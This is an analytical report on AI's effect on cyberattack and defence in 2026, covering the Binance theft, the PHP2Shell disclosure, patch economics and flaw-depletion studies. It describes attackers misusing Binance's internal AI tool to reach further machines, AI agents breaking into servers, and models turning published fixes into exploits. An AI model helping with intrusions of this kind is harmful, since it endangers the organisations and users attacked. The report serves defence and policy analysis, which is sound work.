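On 29 October 2026, hackers working for North Korea stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Other companies froze around $2.5 billion of it, leaving a net loss of about $3.8 billion, according to *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026). The theft would be a huge spike on any graph of harm, but that doesn't by itself make it relevant to an argument about AI.

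The day after the theft, before Binance had explained how the hackers got in, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported one commentator's view that the theft signalled a coming wave of AI attacks. Binance published its first account of the breach on 3 November. Around then its founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI is "making hacking so much easier now", a remark that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treated as blaming AI for the breach. As the exchange's founder, Zhao has an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to a failure of its own controls.

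Roberts took a middle position. He found no evidence that AI agents had carried out the attack, but thought its speed and the way the thieves spread the money across thousands of wallets suggested that they had used AI to improve their methods. This is fairly weak evidence, because North Korean hackers could evidently move stolen money this way before the current models existed. In February 2025, they stole about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and the FBI described them quickly scattering the proceeds across thousands of addresses.

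In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. On 20 October the hackers used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them reach two more engineers' computers. Segal saw nothing new in their other methods, which were a fake recruiter, a poisoned software package, a malicious file, reused passwords and an account with more power to change live systems than it needed. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells a product for spotting suspicious behaviour on video calls, so he has a commercial interest in the threat of fake interviews, but his list can be checked against Binance's account of the operation, which began in June.

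On the evidence so far, Segal's reading is the better one. The internal tool mattered because of what it could access, and an ordinary administration program with the same permissions might have served the hackers just as well. One qualification is that companies tend to give AI assistants wide access, because that is what makes them useful. The hackers also destroyed logs, so nobody may ever establish how much AI they used on their own side.

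The theft is a good reason to restrict what internal AI tools and engineers' accounts can do, and to run unfamiliar code on a disposable machine. It doesn't give much reason to speed up the search for unknown software flaws, because the hackers don't seem to have needed one. The label "Black October" makes it easy to link the theft to such flaws, because some people use it for the burst of critical flaws disclosed that month, while Roberts used it for a wave of hacking that included Binance.

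### The case that intruders still face old limits

Some sceptics accept every test result but still doubt that attacks will become much worse, because of what an intruder has to do after getting in.

In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer drew on Russian cyber operations against Ukraine to argue that intruders face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effect and control over it. The trade-off arises because they have to misuse somebody else's system in secret, which takes stealth and deception. An operation that moves faster is more likely to be noticed or to misfire, and one that aims at a bigger effect needs longer preparation. Maschmeyer wrote before today's models, but his argument also applies to them. AI agents add a great deal of speed, but they can also make an attack very conspicuous, as the Cairn agents did with thousands of failed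 logins on one server.

A related argument is that detection may favour defenders. Attackers need only one way in, but an intrusion then takes many steps, and the defender needs to notice only one of them. A complete attack on AISI's simulated network takes 32 steps. If each step has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm that somebody acts on, an intruder gets through unnoticed only 19% of the time. At 1% per step, it is 72%. AI that sorts alarms well could move a company's chance of catching each step from 1% towards 5%.

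The weak point is the phrase "that somebody acts on". Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, warned that agents of this kind can finish before many security teams have looked at the first alert. Amazon also had to arrange for a government partner to notify the universities, which suggests that 30,000 failed logins had not alerted them. Detection may well favour defenders who have staff and tools watching at all hours, which a small school district does not have.

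The third argument is that the future may look like earlier rounds, in which both sides adopted new tools and most attackers carried on as before. Ahmad took this view of Mythos in the spring. Attackers' behavior gives it some support. Recorded Future (2026) found that they reused established methods after breaking in, whether through new flaws or old ones. Old flaws also remain useful, which gives attackers less reason to pay for new ones. Cisco Talos (2026) calculated that, halfway through 2026, 46% of the flaws under active attack dated from 2025 or earlier.

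This argument is persuasive about the past, and for many organisations it will probably stay true for a while. But it attributes the calm partly to the supply of easy targets. If defenders use AI to close the old holes, attackers will have more reason to look for new ones, and their habit of choosing easy targets could change.

### What specialists expect

In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, 57% of respondents said that AI helps attackers more than defenders in the near term. Bliss and colleagues made the same judgement, and also warned that no accepted measure of attack or defence exists. Without one, respondents probably relied on much the same tests, disclosures and anecdotes as everyone else, so the survey adds less than new evidence would.

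It also doesn't measure how large people expect the difference to be, which a budget depends on. A person can believe that AI helps attackers more and still expect the difference to be small. The result gives some reason to lean towards early action, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend on it.

### Earlier alarms

Predictions of a digital catastrophe date back to at least 1991, when the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor". In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, spoke of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life. Hackers cut power to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours in December 2015, and in 2017 the destructive program NotPetya caused damage that the White House estimated at about $10 billion. Both attacks were serious, but neither came close to the sudden national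 disaster in the warnings. Most of the harm since 1991 has built up steadily through theft, fraud and extortion.

The warnings gave no date, so a quiet year could not count against them. The people who issued them were right that the danger was growing but wrong about the form it would take. People who expect a single disaster will pay for emergency plans, whereas those who expect constant losses will pay for better passwords and backups. Brockman's forecast is better than the warnings because it has a time frame. He spoke of months, so people can check by the middle of 2027 whether he was right.

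The Year 2000 bug had a known deadline from the start. Many programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs, and very little went wrong when the day came. Many people concluded that the threat had been a hoax.

Italy and Russia spent much less than the biggest spenders and had few serious failures, which is some evidence of overreaction. But they also ran software that American and other suppliers had already repaired, and they depended less on computers. The faults were real, too. In Sheffield, an uncorrected program miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome.

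A quiet outcome is therefore ambiguous, and people learn less from it the better they have prepared. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that attacks will become much worse, and then sees six calm months. Suppose also that the chance of such calm is 90% if there is no real danger and 40% if there is, because attackers may be slow. The manager should then lower the estimate to 31%. But if defenders worked so hard in those months that calm had a 70% chance even with a real danger, the estimate should fall only to 44%.

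Comparing organisations that prepared with those that didn't can help show whether a warning was justified. This should work better for AI attacks than it did for the Year 2000 bug, because attackers, unlike a date error, look for unprepared targets. If organisations that patch slowly suffer no more break-ins than similar ones that patch fast, either the threat is smaller than people feared or patching is the wrong remedy for it.

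### Observations that should change the estimate

Each row of the table uses a measure that doesn't rise easily just because people search harder or keep better records. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

| What to watch | Reading so far | Raise the estimate if | Lower it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-days exploited each month, as counted by Google Threat Intelligence Group | 11 on average in 2026, 22 in August | Several months in a row stay above 20 | The count settles back to around ten |
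| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, as counted by Garrity | About 200 in the first half of 2026 | The next half-years reach 300 or more | The count stays near 200 |
| Targets that attackers' agents break into unaided | University servers running a specialist tool | Agents defeat widely used products or closely watched networks | Known cases stay limited to neglected systems |
| Break-ins at slow and fast patchers of similar size | No good public data | Slow patchers fare much worse | The two groups fare alike |

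The period to watch is September 2026 to February 2027, the first half-year since the release of GLM-5.3. Because evidence of exploitation arrives late, reliable figures may not exist before the summer. Until then, a new benchmark record should move the estimate only a little, unless the test includes active defenders. The monthly total of disclosed flaws should hardly move it, nor should a spectacular theft whose method is still unexplained.

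Some organisations can tell that they patch too slowly without waiting for national figures. BeyondTrust's customers had four days before the first attackers arrived, so a company that takes a month to install an urgent fix on an internet-facing machine is already too slow for a flaw like that.

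## Finding and fixing flaws in software already in use

The median time companies took to patch a critical flaw rose from 32 days in 2024 to 43 days in 2025, according to Axios, which cited Verizon's annual study of data breaches. AI models have since made flaws far easier to find, but finding a flaw is only an early step in repairing it.

### The steps of a repair

Finding and fixing flaws follows a fairly fixed order: listing the software, scanning it, confirming the scan's findings, ranking the confirmed flaws, writing a fix, testing it, disclosing the flaw, installing the fix, and checking that it worked. A company does all of this for programs it wrote itself. For software it buys or downloads, the supplier usually scans for flaws and writes the fixes.

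Listing the software an organization runs can be hard, especially in an emergency. PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, needed urgent repair in October 2026. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) described operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the repaired version and how to check that their systems had received it. An AI agent can go through configuration files and network records much faster than a person, but somebody still has to find out why a ten-year-old server is running and who depends on it.

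Scanning for flaws has changed the most. Anthropic reported in May that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

Confirming is slower because someone has to reproduce each fault. Daubois (2026) wrote in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that the team had published 15 flaws since 1 July and closed 106 other reports as duplicates, harmless or impossible to reproduce, about seven for each published flaw. The team uses a restricted OpenAI model to follow a reported attack through PHP's code and to group reports that share a cause, but a person makes every decision. Daubois complained that when raw model output describes a crash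 that can't be reproduced, ruling it out takes as long as confirming a real bug. AI has made such reports easy to write, but the maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project) have to spend time checking them.

A flaw's ranking depends on what an attacker controls and what they gain from the attack, which Daubois said reporters most often gloss over. Two days after the October emergency became public, someone disclosed another PHP flaw, which could be exploited only if a website changed, while running, how it stored visitors' session data. According to Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026), the maintainers left the fix to the regular November update and told users to switch off one feature in the meantime. A model can rank hundreds of flaws by attacker control and gain in an afternoon, provided someone has specified which machines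 are exposed to the internet and which hold patient records.

AI also writes fixes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview for this. Customers of Anthropic's scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. In open-source projects, a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic says companies patched faster because they were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

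By convention, researchers wait to publish a flaw until 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update. Attackers may need much less time. Hido Cohen of the security firm Dream told Axios that one attacker had built a working exploit nine hours after a disclosure, "faster than most patch approval processes even convene". AI can write and run many of the tests a company needs before it installs a patch, but a hospital must still wait for a quiet hour to restart its records system. Afterwards, someone should check that each machine has the new version and look for intruders who got in before the update.

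### Project Glasswing's results

Glasswing's roughly 50 partners scanned their own code. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and passed on what it found.

After one month the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Anthropic gave no overall figure for how many of these the partners had confirmed or fixed. It did publish the figures for its open-source scan, as they stood on 22 May:

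| Stage of the open-source scan | High- or critical-severity findings |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those assessed | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unassessed ones | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a patch. Anthropic gave three reasons, two of them innocent: most of the 90-day periods had not run out, and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it. The third was that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

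Anthropic concluded that progress now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws. Its figures support this, but they also show that most of the backlog had not yet reached the maintainers. More than 4,000 of the model's findings had not been assessed, and Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. A charity that wants to help could therefore pay people to confirm findings as well as to write patches.

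In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers, and said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them and to writing and deploying fixes. OpenAI's programme for open-source projects, *Patch the Planet*, takes the same approach. Engineers review findings before maintainers see them and help to write the patches. The security firm Trail of Bits gives each selected project a week of an engineer's time. In the first week its engineers found hundreds of bugs, submitted 64 code changes and filed 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

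### When findings outrun fixes

Suppose a company used to confirm 100 flaws a month and could install 120 fixes, so it had no backlog. With a better model, it confirms 400 flaws a month, but the same staff can still install only 120 fixes. The backlog grows by 280 a month and reaches 1,680 after six months.

The company can now either find 100 more flaws a month or install 100 more fixes. Suppose attackers would actually use 5% of the flaws. The table shows the results after six months, depending on whether staff handle flaws in the order they arrive or can identify the serious ones without error.

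| Purchase | Backlog | Serious flaws fixed, in order of arrival | Serious flaws fixed, worst first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,680 | 36 | 120 |
| 100 more findings a month | 2,280 | 36 | 150 |
| 100 more fixes a month | 1,080 | 66 | 120 |

Finding more flaws achieves nothing for a company that doesn't rank them, because its staff still install 720 fixes and have a longer list to look at. Installing more fixes nearly doubles the number of serious flaws they remove. If the company ranks its flaws perfectly, the 720 fixes already cover every serious flaw it has found, so it can remove more only by finding more.

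Ranking helps more than either purchase because it takes the company from 36 to 120 without new capacity. Real rankings are imperfect, so the actual result would fall between those numbers. Reviewers of the open-source scan agreed with Mythos Preview's high or critical rating 62% of the time, so the model's ratings are useful for a first sort, but people still have to check them. Serious flaws can also take far longer to repair than minor ones. A company with a growing backlog should probably spend first on ranking, then on repair, and buy more scanning only when no serious flaws are left waiting for repair. It should also protect the list, because 1,680 unfixed flaws would be very useful to an attacker who stole it.

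### The PHP emergency

In 2024 an outside firm audited the PHP language, and a developer fixing one of the firm's findings noticed another flaw, which nobody knew how to exploit at the time. If a visitor's request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could treat half-finished internal data as valid.

PHP's security team drafted several repairs, but each would have broken existing programs, created new ways to crash a server or forced changes to many third-party add-ons. The team worked by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, later called this delay "a structural failure" in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

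On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under Patch the Planet. Its researcher Ryan Austin, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying cause that day, and the cloud security company Wiz reported further findings on 24 August. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Austin credited knowledge of PHP's old bugs with steering the model and doubted that generic prompts would have been enough.

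One flaw let an attacker take control of one common type of web server without a password, before any of the website's own code ran. A second flaw, part of the same emergency, let PHP keep using memory that belonged to an earlier visitor's request. Together they became known as PHP2Shell.

The repair took ten weeks of private work and was the top priority for the foundation's security staff from 11 August. OpenAI said the fix required major changes to the PHP engine, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. Several people worked on it full time, eventually through weekends and around the clock. The foundation said this would have been impossible without its funding.

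The plan was to release everything on Thursday 22 October. On Tuesday afternoon, someone posted the flaws' official numbers on the forum Hacker News with an exaggerated severity score, and PHP's team moved the release forward by a day. (*Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) gave the original date as the 21st, but the foundation wrote that the plan held until two days before the target, which fits the 22nd.) Then Calif published a video of the attack by mistake, and copies spread after the firm removed it. At 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, the software supplier Chainguard released ready-to-run copies of PHP with the fixes already included, so anyone could compare them with the old version.

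The official release followed at 13:40 UTC, according to EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, had prepared the installable packages. Daniel Scherzer, who had joined the foundation only in September, published the code changes at 6:30 a.m. after four hours of sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22*.

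*Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the FBI recommended operators take websites offline if they couldn't update them immediately. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, passed on similar advice. The EU's computer emergency team had already suggested isolating sites from public networks until a fix was available. In *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, Krazit (2026) described many owners taking their sites offline before the fix was released, and judged that an exemplary process had broken down "at the moment of truth".

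### Whether attackers were ahead of the patch

Some reports said attackers used a reconstructed version of the attack before the patch came out. The timing is well supported. Several security companies saw exploitation attempts before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). The earliest reached one of Amazon's decoy servers on 17 October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*).

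That first attempt can't have come from the leaks, which began three days later. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of the flaw, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real server. The attacker may have found the flaw independently or learned of it from an earlier leak.

The evidence that somebody rebuilt the attack from the leaked material is weaker. Chainguard's early release gave attackers about six hours to try, and demonstrations of the attack appeared around the time of the official patch, but their timing doesn't establish that a rebuilt attack worked before the patch. It is fair to conclude that attackers were trying before the patch existed, but nobody has shown publicly that they succeeded. OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the flaws before any attacker did, but the October sighting makes that less certain.

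### Where speed helped

The stalled work of 2024 is the best reason to act quickly. The team treated the flaw as less urgent because nobody could show how to exploit it, and then a researcher with a better model did so in 12 days. Other projects have also recorded flaws that someone once judged theoretical, and they should re-examine those before starting a new scan.

Once Calif had a working attack, it was reasonable to wait, because a partial repair in August would have shown attackers where to look while the rest of the engine was still weak. Even ten weeks were not quite enough, since on 19 November PHP patched seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because a PHP2Shell fix was incomplete (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

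But secrecy is hard to maintain for long, and all three known slips came in its last two days. Calif's video and Chainguard's packages look like launch material that went out early. Coordinators could shorten that final stage by handing such material over later. They also need an emergency release ready, as PHP had. Its team had reserved the right to publish early if details leaked.

Website owners had no such trade-off. Mass attacks began shortly after the patches came out, when many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. For owners who had already tested a way to update quickly, it was best to install the patches as soon as possible.

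### Organisations that fall behind

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls the slowest group "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. They are not rare. In a British government survey cited in the paper, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

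Neglect explains some of this, but Murphy and Stone think many of these organisations took a roughly sensible risk. Skilled attackers were scarce and easy targets were plentiful, so a small manufacturer could expect to be left alone. If customers' data leaked, the customers suffered much of the harm. Companies tend to spend heavily on security only after an attack.

AI can make more firms worth attacking by lowering the cost of an attack. Suppose breaking into a small firm has a 10% chance of earning a criminal $50,000, so the attempt is worth $5,000 on average. If it takes $20,000 of a specialist's time, the attack isn't worthwhile. If a model does most of the work for $1,000, it is, even though the firm hasn't changed. Murphy and Stone add that attackers will build exploits sooner, so a slow firm that learns to fix flaws as fast as today's best defenders may still be too slow.

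Their forecast of many more attacks is plausible but not yet well confirmed, since Garrity's count of quickly exploited flaws had barely changed by June 2026. The survey also makes some small firms look worse off than they are. A shop that rents its email and website doesn't have to patch the servers, because the supplier does. Other small firms may do better to spend money on moving to a well-run hosted service than on patching faster, though they would then depend on the supplier's security. Moving to a hosted service won't help a factory whose machines run on Windows 7.

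Official deadlines press slow organisations to patch faster. In 2021 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix any flaw in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, normally within two weeks for recent flaws. Britain's Cyber Essentials certificate requires organisations to install high-risk and critical updates within 14 days. Two weeks is much faster than the median of 43 days, but an agency could have met a two-week deadline for PHP2Shell and still spent 13 days exposed to mass attacks.

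CISA's catalogue also lists a flaw only once attackers are using it. Easterly, the agency's former director, has warned that there is less and less time to wait for such proof when a product is widely used and internet-facing. A sensible internal rule might keep two weeks as the ordinary limit but allow only hours for a short list of exposed systems. Applying the shorter limit to everything would exhaust staff and lead them to skip tests.

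### The damage a hurried fix can do

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to the Windows computers it protected. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines could no longer start normally, and people had to repair them one at a time.

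The update contained new rules for detecting attacks, not a patch. CrowdStrike sent out such rules quickly and often because attackers' methods change. One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information and another supplied only 20, so the program read memory it shouldn't have. An automatic check failed to catch the mismatch. Customers who had chosen to stay a version behind got the update anyway, because that setting didn't apply to detection rules.

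CrowdStrike could have avoided most of the damage by sending the update to 1% of machines first, which would have delayed the full release by perhaps an hour. The fault crashed machines at once, so it would have shown up in that first group. The company later introduced staged releases of this kind. They work less well for faults that take days to appear, and the last machines to be updated stay exposed for longer.

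A rough calculation helps to decide when testing a patch is worth the delay. Suppose an untested patch has a 1% chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000, for an expected loss of $5,000, and two days of testing would catch the problem. On an internet-facing server with a 2% daily chance of a break-in that would cost $2 million, waiting two days adds an expected loss of about $80,000, so the company should install the patch immediately. On an isolated machine with a 0.01% daily chance of the same break-in, waiting adds about $400, so the company should test first. These numbers are invented, but in an emergency like PHP2Shell the risks to the two machines differ enough that rough guesses will do.

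### Protection where no patch is possible

Sometimes there is no fix, or the owner can't install it. The maker of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, or may withdraw its guarantee if anyone changes the software. Owners in this position usually put the machine on a separate part of the network and allow only the connections it needs. They can also switch off the vulnerable feature or have a firewall block requests that look like attempts to exploit the flaw.

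Mitigations such as firewall rules are often incomplete. The PHP team said that no complete mitigation existed for PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Barnes, 2026). A firewall rule might have stopped the first crude attempts but not a careful attacker, so officials even told owners to disconnect their sites.

Disconnecting a system works, but its users lose the service. Britain warned that some limited government services might be unavailable, and the Finnish government's website was still missing content after it came back online. Japan's government had received no reports of damage from attacks and described its own shutdowns as precautions. Nobody knows how many break-ins the shutdowns prevented.

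Other protections help even when a flaw is unknown or its patch doesn't arrive in time. Anthropic recommended secure default settings, multi-factor authentication and thorough logs for this reason. They limit what an intruder can do after getting in, or at least make the intrusion visible.

Deciding whether to disconnect a system is much easier beforehand. A museum's website can be offline for a day with little harm, so the night-shift technician can have permission to disconnect it. Disconnecting a hospital's appointment system is a harder decision because patients may miss treatment. The hospital's managers need to settle who can order a shutdown at night, and they need paper forms that staff have practised using.

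## Whether repairs add up to lasting security or software must be rebuilt

A company can install every patch on time and still be just as easy to attack next year if programmers add new flaws as quickly as patches remove old ones.

### Flaws removed and flaws added

Let S(t) be the number of exploitable flaws in a program at the start of year t. Then:

S(t+1) = S(t) − removed + newly written

A flaw is removed only once the fix is running on the machines people use. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 5,087 flaws reported to open-source projects, 629 of which the company knew had been patched.

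In the table, an invented program starts with 1,000 flaws, and its developers remove 30% of the existing flaws each year. Only the number of new flaws differs.

| | Little new code: 20 new flaws a year | Fast AI-written code: 400 a year | Fast code, but checks before release catch four in five: 80 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 720 | 1,100 | 780 |
| After 5 years | 224 | 1,277 | 390 |
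| After 10 years | 93 | 1,324 | 287 |
| Long-run level | 67 | 1,333 | 267 |

The number of flaws in a program levels off when as many are removed each year as are added. That level equals the number of new flaws a year divided by the fraction removed each year, so 20 new flaws a year and 30% removal give about 67. The starting number doesn't affect this level, so a huge one-off clean-up makes the program safer sooner but not in the long run, unless it also changes one of the two rates.

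It isn't clear which column describes the future. In April 2026, Schneier's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* described the programs that AI writes on demand as "generally filled with vulnerabilities", though he expected them to improve. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published the same month, warned that AI might make code too complicated for people to understand. Flaws could then become harder to find as quickly as the tools for finding them improve. But the same tools can check new code before anyone runs it, as in the last column.

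The model treats all flaws as equally dangerous. It also assumes that developers can keep removing 30% a year, which may be wrong if the last flaws are the hardest to find.

### Would an attacker have found it anyway?

Fixing a flaw that no attacker would have found prevents no attacks, and it may cause some, because the published fix shows attackers where to look. The security engineer Eric Rescorla expressed this as an inequality in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

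Call the cost of the attacks that follow publication C_pub. These hit people who haven't yet installed the fix. Call the cost of secret attacks, before anyone else knows of the flaw, C_priv. A researcher who reports the flaw brings about C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the flaw too, with probability p, and then the victims suffer both costs. Reporting reduces the expected harm only if:

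p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If public attacks would cost $10 million and secret ones $5 million, a fix is worthwhile only when p, the chance that attackers would have found the same flaw, is above 67%. If automatic updates cut the cost of public attacks to $2 million, p only has to be above 29%. A fix is therefore worth more when attackers would probably have found the flaw themselves and when users install the fix quickly.

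### Two studies of whether flaws run out

Rescorla estimated p from the rate of discovery. If researchers are using up a limited stock of flaws, discoveries should slow down, and any remaining flaw has a good chance of being found soon. If discoveries continue at the same rate, the stock may be so large that a given flaw will probably stay hidden.

Rescorla's cleaned data covered 1,391 flaws from a public database. He looked closely at Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no reliable decline in any of them. Grouping flaws by the year they entered the code gave a clear decline only for 1999. Pooling all the flaws, which exaggerates the decline, gave a half-life of roughly two and a half to three and a half years. Even that decline wasn't enough to justify disclosure, because people would rather suffer a loss later than now. At a discount rate of 3% a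 year, disclosure was justified only if discovery by an attacker was at least 12% more harmful than discovery by a researcher. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to patching and recovery.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), thought that the database often gave flaws the wrong starting date. They dated each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, using its record of code changes. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the first version they studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

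So repair seemed to use up the stock of old flaws, but slowly. Half of those found took more than two and a half years to find, and a statistical model suggested that a third of all the old flaws were still hidden after seven and a half years. Ozment had first estimated faster depletion in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005). OpenBSD was a favourable case, and the two researchers couldn't measure how hard people were searching, so part of the decline may be due to people losing interest in searching. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine of Firefox. Both became more secure, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

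All these estimates cover only the flaws that searchers of the time could find. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Nora Ammann, 2026) mentions a serious OpenBSD flaw that survived for 27 years until Anthropic's models found it in 2026. It was there during most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied. A better searcher in effect has a larger stock of flaws to work through than their model could estimate.

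### AI makes rediscovery more likely

Rescorla assumed that researchers find flaws in random order. If they found them in a fixed order, someone else would soon find any flaw that one person kept quiet about. AI probably makes the order less random, because many people now ask similar models similar questions. Clemens Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, described independent groups using AI to find the same flaw before anyone had published it. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that people report perhaps a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, more than once.

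An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a firmer number. In it, 45 agents running Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects together and found 266 flaws. A smaller search, by agents working separately on the core code, found 21. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, which Anthropic took as a sign that the methods complement each other. But the larger search found 57% of the flaws that the smaller one did. A defender can use this overlap to estimate whether an attacker with a bigger budget would also find a given flaw. An overlap of 57% is enough to justify disclosure when updates are quick, as in the $2 million case above, but not in the $10 million case. The overlap might be lower if the attacker used a different model.

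The same numbers give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Around half of the 266, say 133, were in the core code. If the larger search found 12 out of every 21 flaws there, the core code held about 230 that this model could find (133 × 21 ÷ 12). The true number is probably higher, because two searches with the same model tend to find the same flaws. The larger search also kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate.

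Rescorla was sceptical about routinely publishing familiar kinds of flaw, but allowed that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile. AI raises p, but it also raises C_pub, because models quickly turn published fixes into exploits. Each exploit cost about $2,000 with Mythos Preview, according to the Atlantic Council. The net effect depends largely on how fast people patch.

### Firefox and curl

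Mozilla wrote in April that "the defects are finite" and that it expected to be able to find them all. It reasoned that programmers build Firefox in modules that people can understand, and that AI had found no defects there that a first-rate human researcher couldn't have found. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in most months of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Simon Willison's weblog.

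If that had removed most of the flaws, later counts should be much lower. Firefox 159, released in October, fixed 167 flaws, 108 of them high-severity, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026). EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) followed in November. The 167 is not directly comparable with the earlier 423, because 423 counts a month's bug fixes and 167 counts the official flaw identifiers in one release. Mozilla has also begun to publish a separate advisory for each memory bug it finds itself, instead of grouping them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warned that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. Mozilla is surely right that the defects are finite, but the budget for fixing them could still run out first.

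In *Approaching zero bugs?*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) proposed a better test, which is to track how old each flaw is when it is found. Stenberg leads development of curl, the data-transfer library in which Mythos Preview found a single minor flaw in the spring. If AI tools are removing the existing flaws, developers should soon be fixing only flaws that they introduced recently.

curl doesn't look nearly empty yet. Stenberg's weekly letter of 12 June 2026 counted 18 flaws awaiting announcement, up from 13 a week earlier, and he saw no reason to expect a slowdown. On 5 November an automated Anthropic scan reported 45 more. Stenberg thought that other people would probably have found them otherwise. Some of the 45 may not survive checking, since a week's search by Trail of Bits in June had produced 22 issues and, by the time of the letter, one confirmed vulnerability.

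Any organisation that writes software can run Stenberg's test on its own records. If most newly found flaws are ten years old, many old flaws remain and searching for them is worthwhile. If most are a few months old and there are many of them, the organisation should put more effort into how it writes code.

### Memory-safe languages

In the older languages C and C++, the programmer decides when to reserve memory and when to release it. A mistake can make the program write past the end of the space it reserved, or keep using memory that now holds something else. An attacker who controls the data written there can sometimes take over the program.

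Rust prevents most of this by giving every piece of data a single owner. The compiler, which turns source code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that could use data after its owner has released it. A program stops if it tries to read past the end of a list. Programmers can relax some of the checks in sections marked "unsafe", which they need for tasks such as controlling hardware.

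Google began using Rust for new Android code and left most of the old code in place. Android's memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20% of all Android flaws for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about five million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in its C and C++ code.

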